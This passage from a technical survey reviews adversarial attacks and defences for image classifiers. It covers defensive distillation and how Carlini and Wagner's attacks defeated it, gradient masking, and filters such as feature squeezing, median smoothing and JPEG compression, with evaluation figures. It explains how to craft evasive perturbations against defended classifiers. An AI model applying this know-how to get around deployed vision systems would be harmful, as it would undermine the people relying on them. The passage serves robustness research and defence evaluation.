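They defined robustness as the average smallest share of the image that had to change. This rose from 1.55% to 13.79% on MNIST, an increase of 790%, and from 0.39% to 2.56% on CIFAR-10. However, they estimated the smallest perturbation by running JSMA, so these figures measure how many values JSMA changed, and the true minimum could be much lower.

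In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also defended against the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at T = 100. Distillation had worked against two quite different attacks, but both relied on the derivatives it reduced.

### What happened to the logits

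Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, investigated why JSMA failed. Training rewards the network for giving the correct class a probability close to 1. If the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network can still achieve this by making its logits 100 times larger. They found that the sum of the logits' absolute values (the L1 norm) averaged 5.8 on an ordinary MNIST network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100, an increase of about 83-fold, which is close to the temperature.

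At test time the softmax stops dividing, but the logits remain large. Suppose that they are exactly T times the logits u of an ordinary network. If class s is well ahead of the target t, the target's probability is about exp(−T(uₛ − uₜ)), and its derivative with respect to pixel j is

∂Fₜ/∂xⱼ ≈ T · exp(−T(uₛ − uₜ)) · (∂uₜ/∂xⱼ − ∂uₛ/∂xⱼ)

The factor T makes the derivative larger, but the exponential shrinks far faster. At T = 100, a lead of only 2 in the ordinary logits gives exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. A saliency map computed from the probabilities is then almost entirely zeros and cannot rank the pixels.

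The original JSMA takes derivatives of the logits. Carlini and Wagner learned from the defenders that they had instead attacked their distilled networks with a version that takes derivatives of the softmax outputs.

The logit version avoids the rounding problem but also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to JSMA weighting every non-target class equally. A rise from −100 to −90 in an unlikely class's logit counts as much as a fall from 10 to 0 in the leading class's, although only the fall is likely to affect the label. They argue that larger logits magnify this weakness, because variation among unlikely classes can outweigh the changes that affect the label.

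Larger logits alone cannot explain the second failure. If every logit were 100 times larger, every derivative would be too, so each pair's score would rise by a factor of 10,000 and JSMA would choose the same pairs in the same order. The distilled network's logits must also differ in some other way, perhaps by varying more for the unlikely classes.

### A three-class example

Consider an image with logits of 2 for class A, 0 for B and −6 for C. The label is A and the attacker wants B. Three black pixels have these derivatives:

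| Pixel | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | JSMA score from logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −6 | 3 |

Class C has a probability of 0.0003, too low to prevent a change to B. The best choice is to turn the second pixel white, which gives logits of 0, 2 and −1 and changes the label to B. However, this pixel scores zero because it raises C's logit. The third pixel ranks first because it lowers C's logit, but turning it white leaves the label at A. The pair search would choose the first and third pixels and reach B with two changes instead of one.

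The derivatives of B's probability produce other rankings, depending on the size of the logits:

| Pixel | Logits divided by 100 | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 0.21 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.42 | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| 3 | 0.0076 | 0.053 | 7 × 10⁻⁸⁶ |

With the original logits, the second pixel correctly ranks first. Dividing the logits by 100 makes the three classes almost equally likely, so C counts as much as A and the third pixel ranks first instead. Multiplying them by 100 preserves the correct order in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic all three values become zero. The label is A in every column, and the same change to the second pixel turns it into B.

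The last column is also a counterexample to the defenders' claim that a higher temperature always reduces the derivatives when the logits are fixed. With logits of 200, 0 and −600, raising T from 1 to 100 increases the second pixel's derivative from 6 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to 0.42.

### The repaired attack

An attacker with a copy of the network can undo the scaling. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax and used the derivatives of the resulting probabilities, F̂ = softmax(Z/T). They also replaced JSMA's product with a difference. For each pixel they subtracted the combined effect on the other classes from the effect on the target:

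score(p) = 2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum on the right is zero and the score is twice the derivative of the target's probability. The score has no sign conditions, so it can't exclude a useful pixel for narrowly failing one. This is probably why the attack worked as well on single pixels as on pairs. Using single pixels cut the computation per step by a factor of several hundred.

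On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, Carlini and Wagner's new attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures they tried, from 1 to 100. On an undistilled network it succeeded on 86% of images, with 45 pixels changed. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks and called the comparison not entirely fair, so it does not establish that distillation made the network weaker. The attack's success on the distilled network does show that JSMA's 0.45% success rate was due to JSMA's limitations rather than the network's robustness.

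### Two versions of JSMA and a stronger sparse attack

In "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks", Carlini and Wagner extended the comparison to CIFAR-10. They called the two versions of the attack JSMA-Z, which uses the logits, and JSMA-F, which uses the probabilities. They ran both alongside their own L0 attack. The table gives the average number of pixels changed to reach a random target class.

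| Attack | Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-Z | Undistilled | 56 | 58 |
| JSMA-F | Undistilled | 45 | 110 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Undistilled | 16 | 13 |
| JSMA-Z and JSMA-F | Distilled, T = 100 | Failed | Failed |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | Distilled, T = 100 | 19 | 15 |

On undistilled networks, the probability version of JSMA needed to change fewer pixels than the other version on MNIST but almost twice as many on CIFAR-10. The L0 attack succeeded on every image, and with distillation it needed to change only two or three more pixels.

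The L0 attack repeatedly solves a smaller problem: find the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0)

The function f measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit among the other classes. It ignores the remaining classes, so very unlikely ones cannot distort the search, and it uses no softmax, so its derivatives do not vanish. The constant c balances the size of the change against progress towards the target. The attack starts with a very small c, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it until the search succeeds. Larger logits only multiply f, so adjusting c also compensates for them.

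After each search, the attack restores the pixel that contributes least and searches again from the previous solution. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the derivative of f at that pixel. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of its derivative, resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

Because the L0 attack restores pixels one at a time, it also avoids the search over 36 billion pairs of values that kept JSMA from running on ImageNet. JSMA would have to repeat that search 200 times to change 400 values. On Inception v3, the L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels when untargeted and 5,200 when the target was the least likely class.

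Carlini and Wagner also tested whether a higher temperature protects against a strong attack. On MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, JSMA's success fell quickly as the temperature rose, as the defenders had found. The average distance to the adversarial examples found by the L2 attack did not grow with temperature (correlation −0.05). Distillation may still have made a small difference. With distillation at T = 100, the average L2 distance for a random target was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 without it.

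Dividing the logits by T restored several attacks on distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote, tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The attack failed when it used the distilled network's own derivatives, but it succeeded at every temperature when the attacker computed the examples from an undistilled substitute's derivatives and transferred them to the distilled network.

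The paper introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Under distillation, for example, the saliency map goes blank or ranks the wrong pixels first, yet changing a few pixels still produces the wrong label. Small derivatives do not prove masking, because a model that is truly less sensitive to its input also has them. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can use an attack that does not depend on these derivatives and check whether adversarial examples are now further from the original images.

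Carlini and Wagner showed that adversarial examples built on an ordinary MNIST network can also fool a distilled one. In the attack's objective function f, they replaced the zero with −κ, so that the search continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. At κ = 20, nearly all the examples fooled a second ordinary network. Reaching that rate against a distilled network took κ = 40, so distillation made the transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

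The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives more direct evidence. It uses only the predicted label and no derivatives, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that preserve the wrong label. This is slow, taking about 1.2 million classifications per image on one ImageNet network. The median squared distance from the original image was 0.0036 on an ordinary MNIST network and 0.0042 on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the distance itself about 1.5 times as large. With Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the increase was also larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Distillation therefore probably added a little robustness on CIFAR-10, but far less than the fall in JSMA's success rate implied.

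*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that an attacker can use adversarial examples transferred from another model to evade a defence that disrupts the search for such examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later introduced a separate term, "obfuscated gradients", for gradient masking that necessarily results from a defence's design, such as one that transforms the input at random.

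### The defenders' revision and later cases

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defense's creators, accepted the result and attributed the failure to gradient masking. They proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network classifies each training image 20 times, with a different random set of neurons switched off each time. The more its logits vary across these runs, the more probability the image's new label gives to an extra "outlier" class. The second network learns from these labels and can reject suspicious inputs as outliers.

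On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%. The network recovered the correct digit or flagged the input as an outlier for a large share of the JSMA and fast-gradient examples whose perturbations had an L2 norm below 4, but some settings of an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method still evaded it. Adversarial examples transferred from substitute models worked about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that this version masks gradients less. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

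Large logits can also mislead attacks on networks that nobody has distilled. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a CIFAR-10 model whose loss gradient was zero for almost every input value, so that projected gradient descent had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to produce a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. The AutoAttack tests therefore include a loss that does not depend on the logits' scale. For a correctly classified image, it divides the leading class's margin over the second by its margin over the third:

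DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

In the three-class example this is −2/8, or −0.25, whether or not the logits are 100 times larger.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons that a defence appears to work and later fails, with a saturated softmax as an example. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) again combined a high training temperature with a test temperature of 1 in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at T = 100 on ordinary labels, kept 94.29% accuracy under projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255, while a network trained at T = 1 fell to 0%.

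Under Carlini and Wagner's attack with the same budget, the high-temperature network's accuracy was only 37.32%. Even this figure is probably too high, because the attack was not running at full strength. It left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, although projected gradient descent had reduced that network's accuracy to zero. Xuan and colleagues argue that high-temperature training places each image about equally far from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack has no clear direction and a weak gradient. They acknowledge that the network does not resist targeted attacks such as JSMA.

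## Filters, quantisation and compression as defences, from 2016

A preprocessing defence alters each image before classification, for example by smoothing it, rounding its pixel values or compressing it, and leaves the network unchanged, whereas defensive distillation changes how the network is trained. Most early tests used oblivious attacks, which do not take the defence into account, and checked whether preprocessing restored the correct label.

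### What a filter does to the saliency map

Call the preprocessing step g and the classifier F, so that the whole system computes F(g(x)). By the chain rule, the system's Jacobian is

J(x) = J_F(g(x)) · J_g(x)

The first factor contains the classifier's derivatives at the filtered image, and the second contains the derivative of every filtered pixel with respect to every original pixel. An oblivious attacker uses J_F(x), which omits the second factor and takes the classifier's derivatives at the original image instead of the filtered one.

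If a classifier takes a row of three pixels as input and its output depends only on the middle one, with a derivative of 6, its saliency map is (0, 6, 0). A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours, so each original pixel contributes a third of its value to the filtered middle pixel, and the map becomes (2, 2, 2). An attacker who can change every pixel by ε can still shift the output by 6ε, but an attacker who can change only one pixel by ε can now shift it by at most 2ε, a third of what was possible without the filter.

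Averaging also weakens dense attacks where neighbouring derivatives have opposite signs. In a long row of pixels whose derivatives alternate between 6 and −6, filtering reduces the size of every derivative to 2.

Rounding has a more drastic effect on the saliency map, making it zero everywhere for any classifier. A rounded value stays constant until the original crosses a cutoff and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. JSMA therefore cannot use the map to rank pixels.

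A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If the three pixels are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the median is 0.4. A small change to the third pixel changes the median by the same amount, and small changes to the other two have no effect, so the saliency map (0, 6, 0) becomes (0, 0, 6). This holds only over a limited range, because once the third pixel is brighter than 0.9, the median stays at 0.9.

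When a median filter covers a uniform area, all the pixel values tie. Software that differentiates the filter typically assigns the derivative to one of the tied pixels, although changing that pixel alone doesn't change the output. The saliency map can therefore highlight a pixel that has no effect. A rounding step causes the opposite error, leaving the map blank even where pixels still matter. The chain rule applies in the same way to filters that reduce an image to its edges.

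### What a filter does to a finished perturbation

The Jacobian describes very small changes, but an oblivious attacker submits a finished image in which the changes can be any size. The relevant measure is then how far g(x + δ) differs from g(x).

Rounding erases small changes but not large ones. In the four-pixel toy classifier, the fast gradient sign method turned (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and changed the label from A to B. If every value is rounded to 0 or 1, with 0.5 rounding up, both images become (1, 0, 1, 0). The logits are then 2.5 for A and 0 for B, so the label is A again. The sparse attack brightened only the second pixel, from 0.2 to 0.6, and its result rounds to (1, 1, 1, 0). The logits are then 1.5 for A and 3 for B, so the label is still B.

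Rounding makes this sparse attack easier. It reduces the increase in the second pixel needed to change the label from about 0.39 to 0.3, because 0.5 rounds up to 1. But the saliency map of the rounded system is zero for all four pixels, so this is a small example of gradient masking.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give a more extreme example. An attacker sets every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks like plain grey to a person. Rounding each pixel to black or white can then turn the image into any picture the attacker wants.

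A 3 × 3 median filter erases an isolated white pixel in a uniform black area, because at least eight of the nine values in every window are black. The output is white only when at least five of the nine values are white, so even a solid 3 × 3 block of white pixels shrinks to a cross of five. The attacker needs fewer changes beside a stroke. A black pixel next to a straight white edge already has three white pixels in its window, so adding two more makes the filter turn it white.

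A median filter is less effective against a dense perturbation. If an attack moves every pixel in a uniform area up or down by 0.1, every filtered pixel still differs from the original by 0.1, though the pattern of increases and decreases changes. Median filters should therefore work best against the scattered specks that JSMA produces, and rounding should work best against attacks that change every pixel slightly.

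### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi tested both kinds of filter. They argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives attackers room to work. They called filters that remove it feature squeezers and compared three of them:

- Bit-depth reduction to i bits multiplies each value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds it to a whole number and divides it by 2ⁱ − 1 again. One bit leaves only black and white, and four bits leave 16 levels per colour channel.
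- Median smoothing uses a window of 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels.
- Non-local means looks for patches similar to a given patch in a wider area around it and replaces the patch with their average.

Each attack started from 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The attacks were white-box but oblivious. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The three targeted attacks, on the right, aimed for the next class in the list, for example changing a 3 to a 4.

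| Dataset and squeezer | Clean images | Fast gradient sign | Carlini–Wagner L2 | Carlini–Wagner L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 99.43 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| MNIST, 1-bit | 99.33 | 92 | 83 | 0 | 50 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 98.95 | 59 | 51 | 67 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.84 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 93.11 | 21 | 84 | 7 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 89.29 | 38 | 87 | 88 | 84 |
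| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 91.18 | 27 | 84 | 11 | 44 |
| ImageNet, none | 69.70 | 1 | 10 | 0 | – |
| ImageNet, 4-bit | 68.00 | 5 | 84 | 38 | – |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 65.40 | 22 | 81 | 85 | – |

JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, even on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy because the attacks started only from images the classifier had labelled correctly.

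As expected, reducing MNIST digits to one bit restored most labels after dense attacks and none after Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, while the 3 × 3 median filter was the best squeezer against both sparse attacks, L0 and JSMA. One-bit reduction works well on digits because most pixels are already close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 cannot push a value below 0.2 or above 0.8 past the cutoff. The JSMA figures need some correction because the attack had failed on more than a quarter of the digits before any filtering.

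The 2 × 2 median filter restored 39% of the digits attacked with the L0 method, compared with 67% for the 3 × 3 filter. A likely reason is that a window of four pixels has two middle values, and the researchers' program used the larger. Two neighbouring white pixels on a black background therefore survive the filter.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 4-bit rounding did little against the fast gradient sign method but restored 84% of the images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's L2 method. The L2 method searches for the smallest change that works, while the fast gradient sign method takes a fixed step and often changes the image more than necessary. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distortion was 0.863 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.288 for the L2 method. Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers are better suited to small perturbations. An oblivious test can therefore make the better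 attack look weaker, because an image just across a class boundary is easy to push back.

The same effect probably explains the 38% that rounding restored after the L0 attack on ImageNet. Rounding to four bits changes each pixel value by at most 1/30, so it cannot have undone the attack's large changes.

Other researchers confirmed that median filters work against oblivious sparse attacks. Zuo and colleagues tested a median filter on CIFAR-10 images attacked with JSMA and the L0 method, and it brought accuracy to 79.8% with one classifier and 85.3% with another. Their own defence, which uses inpainting to fill in suspicious pixels from their surroundings, did better. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) introduced a sparse black-box attack and reported that a median filter undid many of the attack's successes on ImageNet.

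Filtering lowers accuracy on clean images. The 2 × 2 filter lowered it by 5.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet, and it also fell in the ZORO experiments. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an entry that put a median filter in front of several adversarially trained ImageNet models and reportedly lost no clean accuracy. Those models may have relied less on the fine detail that the filter removes.

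### Detecting attacks by comparing predictions

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a squeezer alone. They proposed classifying each image twice, with and without squeezing, and rejecting it if the two predictions differ too much. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

score(x) = Σᵢ |F(x)ᵢ − F(g(x))ᵢ|

The score ranges from 0 to 2. If a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original image and 0.2 and 0.8 for the squeezed version, the score is 1.4. The detector uses several squeezers and keeps the highest score, because the defender does not know which attack to expect.

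Detection by squeezing assumes that squeezing an image barely changes the model's prediction if the image is clean but changes it strongly if the image is adversarial. Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold using only clean images, so that the change in prediction exceeded it for no more than 5% of the images used for calibration.

| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
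|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The thresholds reflect how much the squeezers change predictions on clean images. On MNIST the squeezers hardly change them, so the detector can flag an image for a tiny difference. On CIFAR-10, the detector flags an image only when more than half of the total probability moves between classes.

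Detecting an attack is easier than restoring the correct label, because detection only requires a large enough change in the prediction. On MNIST, 1-bit rounding restored the correct label for only half of the digits attacked with JSMA, but it detected every successful attack. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught 83.7% of successful JSMA attacks and 98.1% of successful L0 attacks when they targeted the next class. It caught only 20.8% of successful attacks by the fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest methods tested.

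These rates also depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts. To compare their detector with MagNet, which trains a neural network to reconstruct clean images, the researchers lowered the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%. Detection fell to 61.88%, still better than MagNet's 50.46%. On MNIST, at a false alarm rate of 0.40%, their detector caught 78.75% and MagNet caught 95.61%.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is high if attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector will flag about 58 clean images for every attack it catches.

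### JPEG compression

JPEG compression also works by rounding, but it rounds frequencies instead of pixel values. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe the steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Store the colour channels at a lower resolution, since people see colour less sharply than brightness.
3. Split each channel into blocks and express each block as a sum of wave patterns, from slow to rapid variation.
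4. Divide the strength of each pattern by a step size and round the result. The steps are larger for rapid variation and for lower quality settings.

With a quantisation step of 20, a pattern of strength 8 disappears and one of strength 47 becomes 40. JPEG therefore removes weak, fine-grained patterns, which make up many dense perturbations. An isolated white pixel, however, contributes to all 64 patterns of its 8 × 8 block, so compression is likely to smear it instead of removing it cleanly.

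In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) observed that almost all image datasets consist of JPEG files. A perturbation probably takes an image outside the set of images that JPEG can produce, and compressing the image again might bring it back. They attacked the ImageNet validation images with the fast gradient sign method, compressed them at quality 75 and classified them with the OverFeat network.

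| Step size | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after attack and JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58% | – |
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression reversed most of the damage from the smallest step but little of the damage from larger steps, even though the largest step changed the image barely visibly. The authors concluded that compression was far from a solution.

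They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked. They shuffled the changes that JPEG made to each attacked image among the pixels, then added them to the image. This random noise lowered accuracy to 7%, from 23% without any treatment. The benefit of JPEG therefore depends on where and in which direction it changes the pixels.

Das and colleagues varied the JPEG quality setting on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. They attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest L2 change that crosses a class boundary. Stronger compression at first removed more of the attacks' effect, but at low quality the compression itself caused errors. DeepFool lost much of its effect on CIFAR-10 even at quality 100, which barely alters the brightness channel. They suggested that its perturbations might lie mostly in the colour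 channels, which JPEG reduces at every setting. Since DeepFool's changes are as small as possible, almost any disturbance might have been enough to undo them.

To reduce the errors caused by compression, they retrained a separate copy of the network on JPEG images at each of nine quality levels, a step they called vaccination. Each of the nine networks then classified every image at all nine levels, and the label with the most of the 81 votes became the final prediction.

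| Dataset | Images | Original network | Ensemble with JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| Traffic signs | Clean | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| Traffic signs | Fast gradient sign | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| Traffic signs | DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

The attacks targeted the original network, so part of the gain may come from switching to other networks rather than from compression. The ensemble also requires retraining, and avoiding retraining is one of the main attractions of preprocessing.

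*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared JPEG with the newer JPEG2000 and found that both helped against the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version. JPEG2000 did better, especially at high compression. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to the removal of rapid variation. None of these JPEG studies tested JSMA or another sparse attack.

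### Cropping, reconstruction and quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet. Two were familiar: 3-bit rounding and JPEG at quality 75. The other three change the image more:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random pieces of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges them and averages the predictions. The perturbation remains, but its position and scale change.
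- Total variation minimisation discards about half of the pixel values at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, preferring solutions with little difference between neighbouring pixels. This removes fine variation.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches of clean photographs, choosing patches that resemble the original ones from a database of a million. No pixel value comes directly from the attacked image.

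Guo and colleagues tested against the fast gradient sign method, its iterated version, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, but not against any sparse attacks. Total variation minimisation might do well against JSMA, because it would discard about half of the values JSMA changes and then smooth the rest.

The first test applied the transformations to an ordinary ResNet-50 network, which classifies 76% of clean images correctly. The attacker knew the network but not the transformation. Cropping gave accuracies of 40% to 60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Cropping may have done better partly because the network was trained with random crops.

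The researchers then trained new networks on transformed images, while the attacker continued to use the ordinary ResNet-50. The results were much better. A different network, Inception-v4, combined with cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting, was 70% to 72% accurate under all four attacks, compared with 75.10% on clean images.

This second test changed the network as well as the image, so the attacks also had to transfer between networks. In a third test, they no longer had to, because the attacker had access to the retrained networks, though still not to the transformations. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes an Inception-type network that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples.

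| Defence | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Iterated version | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total variation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

With quilting, a ResNet-50 kept 64% to 66% accuracy when the attacker worked on a different network, but 31% to 40% when the attacker worked on the ResNet-50 itself, so much of the earlier protection came from the change of network. Rounding and JPEG were weak in the third test. Guo and colleagues noted that the comparison with adversarial training favours the transformations, because the attacker did not know about them but knew the whole adversarially trained network.

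Guo and colleagues considered median filters weak because an attacker can use the chain rule to calculate derivatives through them. They recommended transformations that are random and hard to differentiate. These make the derivatives harder to obtain, but may not make adversarial examples for the full system any rarer.

### Oblivious tests in 2026

Researchers still evaluate filters against oblivious attacks. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tests six filters against the fast gradient sign method on three ImageNet networks. Two of the networks, designed for phones and cameras, save computation with depthwise-separable layers, which filter each channel separately before mixing the channels. The test used 500 images that all three networks classified correctly before the attack. The table gives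 the best result for each network at the smallest step size.

| Network | Best filter | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4-bit rounding | 52.23% |
| MobileNetV2 | Blur followed by JPEG | 25.99% |
| EfficientNetB0 | JPEG, quality 50, or moderate blur | 0.6% |

Mukta and colleagues concluded that filters fail on depthwise-separable networks, and that nobody had tested such networks before. But Xu and colleagues had already tested one, MobileNet, on ImageNet. A median filter restored over 80% of the images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's L0 and L2 methods, but only 22% of those attacked with the fast gradient sign method, so the choice of attack may matter as much as the architecture. This also undermines the argument that a filter that fails against the simple fast gradient sign method must fail against every stronger attack, because a filter can do better against the stronger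 attack when the attacker does not know about the filter.

Another reason to doubt the EfficientNetB0 result is that a standard measure of image similarity gave the same very low value, 4.56 decibels, in every setting. That value corresponds to an average difference of more than half the brightness range. The paper attributes it to the network's internal scaling and excludes the network from its comparison of image quality. If the attacked images reached the network on the wrong scale, no filter could have restored their labels. That would also explain why the size of the perturbation made no difference.

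On clean images, EfficientNetB0's accuracy fell from 100% to 55.2% with a 5 × 5 median filter, to 57.0% with 4-bit rounding and to 80.4% with JPEG compression at quality 50.

Mukta and colleagues propose using the filters for detection instead. They report that filtering changes many clean predictions but leaves adversarial ones mostly unchanged. Feature squeezing requires the reverse, but their proposed rule still flags images whose predictions change, so on their own data it would tend to reject clean images and accept adversarial ones. They have not tested the detector.

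Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much an attack must change an image to succeed, instead of fixing the size of the change. They trained networks on clean images after JPEG compression or after denoising by another neural network, and compared them with ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each network, they found the distortion within which projected gradient descent succeeded on 90% of the images. The table converts their results for ResNet-50 on photographs of 30 kinds of food into the root-mean-square change per value, in brightness levels out of 255.

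| Defence | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| JPEG | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Denoising | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 4.53 | 1.92 |

JPEG raised the change needed to fool the network by 17% at the lower resolution and reduced it at the higher one. Adversarial training raised it almost fivefold or more. Across three datasets and four resolutions, an adversarially trained network was the most robust in 11 of 12 cases. Preprocessing sometimes helped a lot. On the food photographs, denoising images before passing them to CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web, raised the required change about fourfold, far more than adversarial training did.

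The paper does not specify whether the attack computed its derivatives through the preprocessing. If it did not, the small gains from JPEG are upper limits, and the large gain with CLIP may be partly due to a poorly directed attack.

Oblivious tests also assume that compression comes after the attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, studied attackers who can alter an image after its compression, so that the network classifies C(x) + η instead of C(x + δ). On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the fast gradient sign method reduced a network's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed images and to 8.5% on compressed ones. They estimate the distance to the nearest wrong label as

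r(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

where m is the lead of the correct class's logit over the next. Compression discards information that supports the correct class, so it can reduce this lead. Compressing an image after the attack can instead remove part of the perturbation and restore the lead.

### The case for filtering

Filters add little processing time. Mukta and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds per image for bit-depth reduction, 0.15 for blurring and 0.74 for JPEG, compared with 390 to 844 milliseconds for classification on an ordinary processor. Detection takes longer because the network has to classify each image at least twice. Das and colleagues pointed out that most operating systems can already produce JPEG files, so even non-experts can add JPEG compression to an existing system.

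A simple filter also needs no access to the network and no examples of attacks, and defenders can combine it with other methods. Xu and colleagues put a 1-bit filter in front of an MNIST network that had been trained against perturbations of up to 0.3. At a perturbation of 0.4, the adversarially trained network alone was 14.84% accurate, an ordinary network with the filter was 87.60% accurate, and the adversarially trained network with the filter was 94.21% accurate.

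Attackers do not always know how a system processes an image before classifying it, and an attack that works on the network alone may fail on the full system. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an example outside image classification, where a printed-style patch in the camera image makes robot-control models fail at their tasks. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the attack's success to 2% in one test. Including the compression in the attack's calculations raised its success to 28.7%, still well below its level without the defence.

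Image classifiers have fared worse against attackers who know about the filter. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) concluded that median smoothing alone does not stop such attackers. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured 5.19% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with JPEG-compressed inputs at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

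## Edge extraction and feature enhancement as defences, from 2018

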